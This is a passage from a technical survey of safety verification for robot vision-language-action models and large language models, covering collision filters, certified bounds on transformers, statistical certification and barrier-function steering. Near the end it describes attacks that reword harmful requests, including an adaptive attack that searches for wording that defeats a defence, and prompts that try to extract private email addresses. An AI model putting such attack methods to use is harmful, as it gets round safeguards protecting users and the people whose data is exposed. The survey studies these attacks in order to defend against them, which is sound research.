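| Group of tasks | Episodes without collision: π0.5 alone | With AEGIS | Tasks completed: π0.5 alone | With AEGIS |
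|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layouts | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Varied goals | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Varied objects | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long tasks | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Success rose on average because collisions often spoil the task. For example, an obstacle that falls over can hide the object the robot is meant to pick up. But on long tasks, success fell by eight percentage points.

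### What the theorem assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never touch the obstacle. They represent each as an ellipsoid and show that the two ellipsoids, once apart, never overlap. To extend this result to the real objects, they assume that AEGIS has identified the obstacle correctly and that each ellipsoid completely encloses the object it represents.

AEGIS does not establish these assumptions. If GLM-4.5V names the milk carton when the real danger is a wine glass, the filter keeps the gripper away from the carton, and the theorem still holds even if the gripper breaks the glass. The third step can also go wrong, because discarding the farthest 20% of points removes stray measurements but could also remove the neck of a bottle.

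With AEGIS switched on, 31% of episodes still included a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute these mainly to choosing the wrong obstacle, misplacing it or underestimating its size. They also mention collisions by other parts of the arm, which the theorem does not cover. These collisions are consistent with the theorem, but the 68.9% of episodes without one is a test result that the theorem does not guarantee.

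### Three attempts to assume less

Filters published in 2026 each replace a different part of this chain.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter, KNOWS, that does without the model that names the hazard. KNOWS treats every object as an obstacle except the one the robot is reaching for. It identifies that object from the vision-language-action model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next calculation. The model contains many sets of these weights, called heads. Park and colleagues recorded the heads over four episodes and found a few that consistently concentrated on the object the robot was approaching. KNOWS uses the best of these and divides each object's share of attention by its area in the image, so that large objects don't score highest just because of their size. If no object scores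 clearly higher than the rest, the filter treats all of them as obstacles.

This takes less than a millisecond, so KNOWS can repeat it at every step, whereas AEGIS identifies and measures the obstacle only at the start. KNOWS still assumes correct recognition, though in another form. If attention settles on the wrong object, the filter stops protecting that object and keeps the gripper away from the right one. KNOWS protects only against collisions with the gripper, and Park and colleagues call their h a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

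*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to name obstacles. Its program divides the workspace into small cells and marks each one as occupied or free. It computes h by solving Poisson's equation, with h set to zero on every obstacle's surface and the sum of h's second derivatives negative in the free space. In a corridor with walls at x = 0 and x = 1, for example, the equation h″ = −2 has the solution h = x(1 − x), which is zero at both walls and positive between them. The same equation in three dimensions gives a smooth barrier function for obstacles of any shape.

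The filter enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm. Every spot on the arm's surface lies within a small distance ε of one of these points, and the program thickens every obstacle by ε. If the points stay clear of the thickened obstacles, the whole arm stays clear of the real ones. When the robot picks something up, the program adds points for the held object.

The guarantee now depends on the map being conservative, meaning that it marks every cell an obstacle occupies. This is a weaker assumption than correct recognition, but hidden objects still violate it. The tests on a real arm also still relied on recognition for one step. The robot has to touch the object it picks up, so a detection network found that object and the program erased it from the map. A detection mistake would remove an obstacle from the map.

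Agarwal extends AEGIS to moving hazards. The filter protects the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and follows the hazard by tracking its pixels. Agarwal states that the theorem no longer applies, because it requires a stationary hazard, exact measurements and continuous corrections, while the system updates an estimated position every quarter of a second. If no movement satisfies all five conditions, the system makes the model's original movement. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

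All three groups used SafeLIBERO scenes, and two added moving obstacles. The groups counted collisions differently, so the figures below are comparable only within the same test.

| Test | Filter | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles (Wilkinson and colleagues) | None | 77% | 49% |
| Fixed obstacles (Wilkinson and colleagues) | AEGIS, given the correct obstacle | 27% | 68% |
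| Fixed obstacles (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Whole-body filter | 9% | 56% |
| Moving obstacles (Park and colleagues) | None | 76% | 69% |
| Moving obstacles (Park and colleagues) | Correct obstacle, located only at the start | 71% | 64% |
| Moving obstacles (Park and colleagues) | KNOWS | 27% | 69% |
| Five kinds of motion and one stationary case (Agarwal) | None | 66% | 63% |
| Five kinds of motion and one stationary case (Agarwal) | AEGIS | 36% | 63% |
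| Five kinds of motion and one stationary case (Agarwal) | Five ellipsoids with tracking | 27% | 61% |

The second row suggests that naming the wrong obstacle is only part of the problem, because AEGIS still had collisions in 27% of episodes when Wilkinson and colleagues told it which object to avoid. Held objects seem to matter more, since the whole-body filter's collision rate rose from 9% to 23% without the extra points for them. But the whole-body filter's caution also meant that it completed fewer tasks than AEGIS, and the share of episodes that were both successful and free of collisions was about the same for the two (52% and 54%).

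Agarwal measured the effect of perception directly, using a hazard that moves 30 cm away during the task. The collision rate was 46% without a filter and 22% with the complete system. When the filter received the hazard's exact shape and true motion from the simulator, the rate was still 18%, so perfect perception would remove only a small part of the remaining collisions. The rest must have other causes, possibly including the unprotected upper arm and the approximate model of the forearm's motion. Some may not involve the arm at all, since Agarwal counts an episode as a collision if the hazard shifts by more than a millimetre, even if another object pushed it.

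Average collision rates can also hide a recognition failure. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object. The overall collision rate was identical to the rate with the correct name. In tests on a physical robot, the arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it, while completed placements fell from 13 to 11.

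### Safe but lost

A robot can stay safe without finishing its task. Hu and colleagues noticed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the gripper over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the training demonstrations. The vision-language-action model then behaved erratically and never resumed the task, which may be one reason for the lower success on long tasks.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, address this by changing the demonstrations. They kept the number of demonstrations the same but mixed direct, curved and sideways-shifted paths instead of repeating the direct one, so the model had already seen many of the places a filter might push it to. On a real arm with obstacles in the way, up to 90% of runs were both safe and successful, compared with 0% for the ordinary models. The safety still comes from the filter, which relies on the same assumptions about perception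 as AEGIS.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

All of these filters prevent contact between shapes. LIBERO-Safety, Cui and colleagues' benchmark, covers a wider range of hazards with 75 simulated tasks in five groups. Two groups are purely geometric and require the robot to avoid either clutter on a table or a human hand holding an object in mid-air. Another group involves working with a person, and its rules can limit how hard the gripper presses on a hand, which can't be expressed as a distance. In the fourth, the robot must grasp each object by a suitable part, so it needs to know what the object is for.

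Cui and colleagues trained eight vision-language-action models on nearly 20,000 collision-free demonstrations. The best overall, π0.5, completed between 51% and 63% of the tasks in the two geometric groups without breaking a rule. They also built a distance-based filter that steered a real arm around a fragile bottle, which the arm had knocked over without the filter. The filter penalizes violations of the barrier condition rather than forbidding them, so it gives no firm guarantee even with perfect perception.

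The fifth group tests whether a model refuses a dangerous instruction. The model receives an image and an instruction and classifies the action as safe or unsafe, without any robot moving. Cui and colleagues used two models designed for reasoning about robot tasks.

| Dangerous instruction | Refused by RoboBrain2.0-7B | Refused by RynnBrain-CoP |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 80% | 56% |
| Harmless wording, but physically dangerous | 40% | 72% |
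| Dangerous only because of the surroundings | 20% | 36% |

A barrier function cannot do this job, because it needs an inequality before it can enforce anything. Once someone has decided that a full cup must not pass over a laptop, and a program has located both, the rule is as geometric as avoiding a bottle. Working out that the rule applies is the difficult part. *Latent safety filters* are designed to learn this step. They estimate danger from a learned model's internal representation of the scene instead of from measured distances. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes one that takes its rule in words. In tests it kept a robot arm away from a forbidden object while allowing it to touch a harmless one, so it was not simply avoiding everything. It followed such rules "to a meaningful extent", which is a test result rather than a guarantee. As Wilkinson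 and colleagues point out, such filters are only as reliable as the learned model behind them.

### A small verified network behind a large one

Corsi and colleagues return to verifying the network itself, but only a small part of it. Their system, FEARL, splits the robot's program in two. A large network takes the camera image and the instruction and condenses them into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, takes that list and readings from a simple sensor and chooses the action. In one simulated test, the large network was a vision-language-action model that produced 16 numbers. The sensor was a laser scanner that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions, and the wheeled robot could turn left, turn right or drive forward.

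The verifier checks the small network against rules about the laser readings. For example, the robot must not drive forward if the three middle rays all measure less than 0.2 m. The rule has to hold for every possible list from the large network, so it doesn't matter whether that network has misread the instruction or detected an object that isn't there. Nath and colleagues removed an unverified planner from their proof by fixing its route in advance. FEARL instead lets the large network influence every action, and assumes only that its outputs stay between −1 and 1.

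The guarantee is weaker than a proof that the robot never hits anything. The rules are open-loop, like the ten for the ACAS Xu networks, and no theorem connects them to the robot's motion. They can also contradict each other. When obstacles are close on one side, the rules forbid both turning toward that side and driving forward. In a narrow dead end, with obstacles close on both sides, no action is permitted, because the robot has no command for stopping.

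The verification is also partly statistical. For the version with the vision-language-action model, it certified 91.2% of the small network's possible inputs in about 45 minutes. The claim is that, with 99.99% confidence, the network breaks a rule on at most 0.5% of this certified volume. But a robot does not visit all inputs equally often. Corsi and colleagues prove that the share of time spent breaking a rule is at most

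0.005 × D × 0.912,

where D is how many times more often the robot encounters its most common inputs than it would if all inputs were equally likely. The small network has 27 inputs. If just eight of them stay within half of their range, D is at least 2⁸, or 256, and the limit comes to 117%, which rules out nothing.

Outside the certified region, a program checks each action while the robot is running and replaces any that would break a rule. The simulated robot broke rules in 2.7% of test episodes without the program and in none with it. The success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%, although the program replaced only about 1% of actions.

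Corsi and colleagues also ran a version of the system on a real wheeled robot. It had no collisions in 18 runs, while 27.8% of runs without the protection ended in a collision. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15%. In one run, the tracking system reported the wrong position and the robot lost its way, but it still avoided obstacles because the safety rules used only the laser scanner.

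This separation is FEARL's main advantage over AEGIS. FEARL's safety rules rely on a direct measurement of distance, which engineers can calibrate, rather than on a network's interpretation of an image. The scanner still misses anything above or below the flat plane it scans, such as an overhanging tabletop. The rules can also express only conditions on distance. Corsi and colleagues give the example that a robot should not put a glass cup down near the edge of a table. The rules cannot capture this because a laser scanner cannot detect that the cup is glass.

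## Verifying a transformer language model directly

The work on robot filters proved nothing about the large network, and FEARL verified only a small network behind it. A more direct approach is to run a verifier on the language model itself. Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, networks whose central operation, *attention*, lets the calculation for each token draw on the other tokens in the text. Since 2020, researchers have proved theorems about small transformers, most with one to six layers, that classify reviews as positive or negative. Current language models are far larger, and they write text instead of choosing between two labels.

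### Why attention is harder to bound than ReLU layers

A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its *word vector*. An attention layer computes three more vectors from each token's vector: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It then updates each token's vector in three steps.

1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token in the text, number by number, and adds up the products. Each sum is a *score*.
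2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The formula, *softmax*, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
3. It multiplies every token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Each layer has several heads, which run this calculation with different parameters.

A ReLU network multiplies varying inputs only by fixed weights, so it is linear except at the bend in each ReLU. But attention also multiplies varying quantities by each other. If a word vector can shift, so can the query and key computed from it, and their product is a curved function of the word vector.

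Bound propagation needs linear upper and lower bounds on the product of q, a number in a query, and k, a number in a key. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) derived formulas for these bounds in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* and built the first verifier for transformers. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, the formulas give qk ≤ q, which is true because k never exceeds 1. But the bound can be loose when q and k depend on the same shift x. If q = x and k = 1 − x, the product x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25, while the bound q rises to 1, four times the true maximum. For a sentence of 32 tokens, one attention layer in their models multiplies about 260,000 pairs of query and key numbers.

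Softmax loosens the bounds further. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, and each score can vary by 1 in either direction, the first token's weight lies between 0.50 and 0.98. A crude verifier that bounds the exponential and the total separately would divide the largest exponential by the smallest total and get an upper bound of 6.5, although no weight can exceed 1. Linear bounds preserve only part of the dependence between the exponential and the total.

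Tracing all the dependencies backwards through the network is also slow, because every token can affect every other. Shi and colleagues carry the bounds forwards through attention layers and backwards through the rest. On one small model, this cut the time from 141 seconds to 24 with almost no loss of precision.

### How far the certificates reach

Shi and colleagues trained models with one to three layers to label Yelp reviews and sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They let one word's vector shift in any direction and computed the largest distance at which they could prove the label stays the same. For comparison, they replaced that word with each other word in the vocabulary and measured the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The table gives averages over ten test sentences. The tests with two shifting words used shorter sentences.

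| Reviews | Layers | Certified shift, one word | Nearest word that changes the label | Certified shift, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.290 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.078 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.035 |
| Film | 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 0.229 |
| Film | 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.149 |
| Film | 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 0.083 |

The true limit for one word lies between the certified shift and the distance to the nearest label-changing word. That distance hardly changes with depth, which suggests that the certified shift shrinks because the bounds get looser, not because deeper models are more fragile. Even so, the method does much better than adding separate ranges, which certified a shift of less than a billionth for the three-layer models. The researchers also made the models easier to verify by removing part of a standard normalisation step. They left out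 BERT, a widely used language model, because it was too hard to bound tightly.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the limits on products. In the example above, qk is at most q, but it is also at most k. The smaller of the two is a better limit than either alone, but it has a crease where q = k, and following both flat pieces through every product would multiply the number of cases exponentially. Liu and colleagues write the smaller one as

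q − ReLU(q − k).

The verifier can now treat the crease like any other ReLU and replace it with a line whose slope α is between 0 and 1. The limit becomes (1 − α)q + αk, which is the 2020 limit when α = 0. With α = 0.5 it is (q + k)/2, which in the example always equals 0.5, half the earlier bound. The same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks adjusts all the slopes together.

They tested this on ten models, including TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. In each of the 1,400 tasks, one word could shift. With one layer the new method made little difference, but with six layers it certified shifts up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method did. It was also much slower, averaging 974 seconds on the six-layer film-review model, compared with 11 for the 2020 method. Both papers report the largest certified shift for each sentence, not the share of sentences certified at a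 fixed shift.

### Where the slack comes from

A small certified shift can mean that the model is fragile or that the verifier is imprecise. To distinguish these cases, *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies a single attention head, for which the exact worst case can sometimes be computed.

The main obstacle is multiplying a varying query by a varying key. Softmax is less of a problem, because once the range of every score is known, a short formula gives the exact range of each weight. If the tokens can take any values in a box, finding the worst case is NP-hard, even for a text of two tokens. Ataei also proves that when a score can vary over a range of between 1.12 and 2, no fast algorithm can always approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. If the query is fixed, or if each token must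 come from a short list, a program can find the exact worst case quickly.

Ordinary bound propagation loses precision because it bounds one operation at a time. Suppose the point (x, y) can be anywhere inside a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and the goal is an upper bound on x² + y². Each square can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives 2, but the sum never exceeds 1. The error grows with the number of variables. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 numbers in each token's vector. For the nonlinear part of one calculation in its normalisation step, separate bounds are 767 times too large.

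Ataei's certificate instead handles all the products in a head together. Ataei tested it on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with five short prompts, letting the vector of every token a head reads shift by a small fraction of its length. The next table shows the median overestimate of how far a head's output can move, as a percentage of the true distance. CROWN is the bound-propagation method that α,β-CROWN builds on.

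| Shift allowed | Overestimate by CROWN | Overestimate by the joint certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 9.8% |

Computing the joint certificate took about 22 seconds for each head and prompt, while CROWN took about 0.02 seconds. These results are for heads given only the first five tokens of a prompt, and the calculation grows with the length of the text.

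They also concern one head, measured along one direction, so they don't establish which word GPT-2 writes next. Proving that would require carrying the bounds through all twelve layers. Ataei examined the first step of such a proof, from one layer to a head in the next, and considered only the curved part of the effect. The theory predicted that bound propagation would overestimate this part by a factor of 140 in the median case. At the smaller shifts, where the theory fits best, CROWN's actual bounds were even looser.

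### What such a certificate says

A typical certificate for a review classifier might guarantee that "The food was great" keeps its positive label whenever the vector for "great" moves by no more than 0.07. This covers infinitely many vectors but possibly very few words, because word vectors are scattered points and most of the space between them corresponds to no word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and point to methods that draw a box around the vectors of a word's meaningful substitutes. If the verifier certifies that box, the label stays the same whichever of those substitutes is used. This is useful for a spam filter, since attackers try to fool classifiers by replacing words with synonyms.

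A proof that a model never gives harmful advice would have to cover every prompt that anyone could write, whereas the classifier's certificate covers only variations of one sentence. It would also need a definition of harmful text, and there is no agreed definition. The classifier's certificate doesn't need one because the original label is known to be correct, so it is enough to prove that the label doesn't change.

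The certificate is also open-loop, like the 2017 rules for the ACAS Xu networks. If a small shift changes which token a language model produces, the model's next input contains a different token and may lie far outside the certified region. A proof about a complete answer would have to cover every such branch.

### The number of texts and their shape

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. If each could take 100 values, there would be 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, cases, and a computer checking a million per second would finish in under three hours. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible inputs of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its output must, in the worst case, try every possible input.

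The number of possible inputs does not by itself rule out a proof, however. ACAS Xu's inputs are real numbers, so they can take infinitely many values, and verifiers handled whole boxes of them at once. The same approach can work for words. If each of 20 tokens can be any of ten synonyms, there are 10²⁰ possible texts, but for a single attention head, Ataei's exact method needs only about 2,000 scores to find the worst one.

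The greater problem is describing the right set of texts. For a car, "between 49 and 51 m from the wall" groups states that call for similar braking. Text has no comparable measure of distance. "Take this with alcohol" and "Never take this with alcohol" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. A request for the same dangerous instructions can be asked directly, written in Finnish, framed as dialogue for a novel, or split across five messages, and these versions differ in length and share almost no tokens. A box large enough to contain them all would also contain an enormous number of harmless texts that should get a different answer, so no single rule about the output would suit the whole box.

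Agarwal and colleagues conclude that practical verification needs input sets with a compact formal description, such as a pattern that a simple machine can recognise. Such a pattern can describe every text formatted as an email address, but nobody has written one that matches every request for harmful advice.

### What an algorithm can decide in principle

A question is *decidable* if some algorithm always finishes and gives the correct yes or no answer. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a basic question is decidable: does any text make a given transformer output 1? A verifier that could answer this could search for rule violations, as Reluplex does for aircraft networks.

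Their results concern *encoders*, transformers that read a whole text and output one number, like the review classifiers. They prove that the question is undecidable for encoders with the following properties:

- the text can have any length, and the arithmetic is exact
- attention uses *hardmax*, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token, or shares it equally in a tie
- a small ReLU network can adjust each score after the query and key are multiplied
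- each token's vector can include its position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i

Some transformer encoders can check whether a text correctly describes a solution to a certain kind of tiling puzzle. No algorithm can decide, for every such puzzle, whether a solution exists, so none can decide, for every such encoder, whether there is a text it accepts. This result depends on the assumptions made about the encoder.

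| Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| As above | Undecidable |
| As above, but the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length | Undecidable |
| Text of at most n tokens | Decidable; NP-complete if the problem states n in tally marks, NEXPTIME-complete if it states n as a binary number |
| Any length, fixed number of bits, position signals that repeat, softmax or hardmax | Decidable, in the class NEXPTIME |
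| Any length, fixed number of bits, any position signals | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can solve the hardest of them in polynomial time.

Actual language models use numbers with a fixed number of bits and accept texts only up to a maximum length, so the question is decidable for them. With a limit of 20 tokens, an algorithm that checks all 10¹⁰⁰ texts would be correct, but it could never finish in practice. The undecidability theorem also rules out only methods that always reach an answer, so a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", as bound propagation does, can still prove many individual cases. The practical obstacles are therefore loose bounds, the amount of computation required and the lack of a specification.

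The theory is less favourable for models that write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before they answer. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, note that an idealised transformer with a scratchpad can carry out any computation that a computer can. If its space is unlimited, therefore, no algorithm can determine in every case whether it will even finish.

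### Checking a tree of likely outputs

Proofs about the whole model are infeasible, so researchers have developed methods that prove less. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts from a single prompt and examines only the most likely continuations.

The program LLMChecker runs the language model on the prompt and keeps the most probable next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%, or their number reaches a cap, such as three. It repeats this for each resulting text, up to a chosen length, to build a tree of texts with a probability on every branch. At each step, it assigns the total probability of the omitted tokens to a dead end that represents all other continuations. A scoring program, such as one that counts male and female terms, gives each text a number. A *model checker*, a tool that examines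 every path through a system with finitely many states, then calculates the exact probability of reaching a text with a given score.

The approach is possible because most tokens are very unlikely at any given point. In Google's Gemma model, the three most probable tokens reach the 90% threshold on average. Gross and colleagues applied the method to Gemma, Llama, Mistral and other models, and found that replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym could change the results significantly. A result for one prompt may therefore not hold for a slightly different wording.

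The calculation is exact for the tree, but the tree covers less of the model's behaviour as the text grows. Three branches per step give 59,049 texts after ten tokens and about 3.5 billion after 20. If the tree keeps 90% of the probability at each step, it retains 35% after ten tokens and 12% after 20. Suppose the model checker finds a 2% chance of a biased phrase within ten tokens. The other 65% of the probability lies outside the tree, so the true chance could be between 2% and 67%. Keeping 99% at each step would leave only about 10% outside after ten tokens, but the tree would need many more branches. A result of zero means only that no likely continuation breaks the rule, and the outputs that matter for safety are often rare.

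### Replacing the transformer with a simpler machine

Another approach is to translate the transformer into something that existing tools can analyse. Agarwal and colleagues use a *weighted automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states where each token moves it from one state to another with a given weight. Mature algorithms can compare two of these machines or check one against a rule.

The translation starts from a transformer with one attention layer. Softmax attention is a ratio of two sums, so a simpler network that reads one token at a time can compute it by keeping two running totals. A program then records this network's output for every input formed by joining a beginning and an ending, each up to a maximum length, and compresses the table of outputs into an automaton.

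With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of only two, the table would have about 10 billion rows and as many columns, so the full procedure is feasible only for tiny vocabularies. The automaton also only approximates the transformer, and only on short texts, so a proof about the automaton applies to the transformer only to the extent that someone can bound the difference between them. Agarwal and colleagues provide a statistical test of whether a model's outputs come from a distribution close to some automaton, but the result holds only with a stated confidence and within a stated error.

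Jiang and colleagues work with C-RASP, a small programming language that can express many of the patterns transformers can learn. Its programs work mainly by counting. To check that the brackets in a text match, for example, a program counts opening and closing brackets as it reads. The brackets match if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the two totals are equal at the end. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and use a model checker to prove properties of them, for example that two programs accept exactly the same texts. Learning and checking a program took at most 300 seconds in total for each test problem, although the general problem is undecidable.

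These proofs hold for texts of any length, unlike the bounds on attention. But the C-RASP programs they cover come from examples of texts to accept and reject, not from the weights of a trained transformer. A proof about a program would therefore apply to a language model only if someone also proved that the two behave the same way.

### Estimating a failure rate for described prompts

The method that works on the largest models treats them as black boxes. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) precisely describe a range of realistic prompts and estimate how often the model fails on them. They argue that verification that analyzes a model's internals fails on modern language models because it scales badly, loses precision and needs parameters that companies keep secret. They also regard small shifts in word vectors as toy specifications.

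Lumos is a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. The user supplies a graph, which is a set of items with links between related ones. In one example, each item is a question that invites a harmful answer, and questions with similar meanings are linked. The program follows a random path through the graph and sends the questions to the model one at a time in a conversation. Other Lumos programs fill in templates or generate images. Each run draws a prompt independently from the same distribution, and a test checks whether the model's response is acceptable.

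The number of failures then gives a range for the true failure rate, by the same binomial reasoning Lin and Bansal used for vehicles. For example, if 30 of 100 random prompts produce a failure, the true rate for that distribution of prompts is between 21% and 40% with 95% confidence.

Chaudhary and colleagues used this method to test Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, on driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. They found, with high confidence, that it responds safely at most 10% of the time in these scenes. They also tested whether Qwen-3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, would reveal private email addresses and similar details when prompts tried to extract them. The chance that it does is at least 24%, with 95% confidence. For this test they added a verifier that analyses the possible outputs for each prompt, so the result does not depend on a single random answer.

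Both results are strong evidence that a model is unsafe for a particular use, but evidence of safety is harder to obtain this way. If a company shows that at most one in a thousand prompts from some distribution leads to a harmful answer, a service that receives a million such prompts a day could still give a thousand harmful answers. Like Lin and Bansal's bound, the certificate gives no protection against someone who searches for the failures. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it, and that prompt may produce a harmful answer nearly every time.

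Chaudhary and colleagues accept that isolated failures are inevitable when the range of inputs is so large, and they call statistical certification the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed models. This is a judgement about current methods rather than a proven result. The guarantee depends on how well the description matches the prompts people send. A graph of harmful questions written this year does not include attack methods developed later, so the user has to update the description and rerun the test.

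## Barrier functions applied to text generation

Chaudhary and colleagues measure how often a language model fails. Other researchers try to prevent failures as the model generates text, using the kind of safety filter that stops a car short of a wall. The filter needs a measure of how far the current state is from danger. A car's filter calculates this from a formula based on distance and speed, while a text filter gets it from a *classifier*, a network trained on labelled examples to score text as acceptable or unacceptable.

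*Taming AI Bots* (2023), an early study of chatbots as control systems, questioned this substitute before the filters existed. It argued that a classifier without a sharp boundary cannot in general provide guarantees and may act too late.

### Filtering tokens with a text classifier

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Their goal in the experiments was cheerful text rather than safe text. They used RoBERTa, a small language model trained to give a text separate scores for positive, neutral and negative sentiment, and defined

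h = positive score − the larger of the other two scores.

At each step, the filter goes through the possible next tokens in order of probability, appends each one to the text and scores the result. A token passes if

h(text with the token) ≥ (1 − α) h(text),

which is the stepwise barrier condition. If the current text scores 0.6 and α is 0.3, the longer text must score at least 0.42. With α = 1 the filter becomes a plain blocklist that accepts any score of zero or more. Once 30 tokens have passed, the program rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws one of them.

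The one-line proof is that if the text starts with h ≥ 0, every token that passes the filter keeps it there. But the proof assumes that some token always passes. The car can always brake fully, whereas nobody has shown that every acceptable text has an acceptable next token. The search for a token that passes can also be long. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) reports a later test in which the filter, at its strictest setting (α = 0), rejected about 10,500 tokens for each text of up to 30 tokens.

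In the 2024 test, the language model Llama 3 8B wrote 100 continuations of a sentence that began "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". The blocklist rejected 210 tokens per continuation on average, and the filter with α = 0.8 rejected 138. Miyaoka and Inoue conclude that the barrier condition achieves the goal with fewer interventions. Their later test, with 50 openings from Reddit, does not clearly support this. The blocklist rejected 368 tokens per text, and the barrier filter rejected between 299 and 575 at every setting except the strictest.

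A reader may also disagree with the classifier when it gives a text a high score. One continuation that passed the blocklist included the sentence "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." In the later test, a second language model, GPT-5-mini, rated how positive the texts were on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter had kept the classifier's own score from going negative, but GPT-5-mini's average rating was between 0.35 and 0.39 at every setting except the strictest, compared with 0.24 without a filter. The strictest setting averaged 0.66, but some of its text broke down into strings of cheerful hashtags.

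Part of the problem is that RoBERTa was trained on complete texts but here has to score unfinished ones. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter might block after the third word. To avoid this, they generate several tokens before each check. With three tokens at a time and two candidates at each step, every text ended up positive, compared with 70% for a method that took the better of two candidates. *RBCBF* describes another remedy, which is to return to an earlier point in the text and continue differently.

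### Correcting the hidden state

A text classifier has to run again for every candidate token. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, which avoids this with classifiers that read the hidden state the language model has already computed.

To train them, Tran and colleagues collected each model's answers to 320 harmful requests, worded in several ways. An existing classifier labelled every answer as safe or unsafe, and every token in an answer received the same label, so a polite opening phrase counts as unsafe if the answer later becomes harmful. This produced about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model.

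Four small networks learned from these examples, and a state counts as safe only if all four give it a score of at least zero. Their scores h₁ to h₄ combine into a single barrier function,

h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh₄)),

which is smooth and never exceeds the lowest of the four. With κ = 100, the value in the main tests, it is almost equal to the lowest score.

Let z be the hidden state at the model's twentieth layer for the current token, and v the change from the previous token's hidden state to z. If any score is negative, the program replaces v with the nearest movement u that satisfies the barrier condition,

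∇h(z)·u ≥ −αh(z).

Here ∇h(z), the *gradient*, is the direction in which h rises fastest, with a length equal to how steeply it rises. The left-hand side is therefore the rate at which the movement u raises the score. The solution is a formula, so the program does not have to search for it:

u = v + max(0, −αh(z) − ∇h(z)·v) ∇h(z)/|∇h(z)|².

The program adds just enough uphill movement to meet the condition. Suppose each unit of uphill movement raises h by 1, and the model's own movement lowers h from 1 in the previous state to −2 in the new one. With α = 0.1, the condition requires h to rise by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from the previous state. The program therefore adds 3.2 units, 3 to cancel the drop and 0.2 for the required rise, and the corrected state scores 1.2. If the previous state had scored −1, the corrected state would score −0.8 and still be outside the safe set. Tran and colleagues' theorem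 guarantees only that each correction multiplies the violation by e^(−α), a reduction of about 10% in this example.

Unlike the car's filter, BarrierSteer acts only once a score is negative. It then moves the hidden state back toward the safe set, which is possible because a program can overwrite a hidden state. Because the score is already negative, a larger α requires a faster return to the safe set, whereas it let the car approach the wall faster.

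A BarrierSteer correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model tested. SaP, an earlier method with straight boundaries between safe and unsafe states, searches for each corrected state in small steps. It takes 191 milliseconds with 100 steps and 140 with one, so BarrierSteer is 79 times as fast as SaP with 100 steps and 58 times as fast as SaP with one.

### Attack success and side effects

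Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four models against ten kinds of attack, meaning ways of wording a harmful request so that a model answers it. Some are automated searches, some are prompts written by people, and one is a direct request. The training data came from nine of the ten, but the test used 80 harmful requests that had not appeared in training. The tenth, an adaptive attack, was not used in training. It searches for wording that works while the defence is switched on.

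Each cell below gives the percentage without BarrierSteer and then with it. The last two columns are scores on ordinary benchmarks.

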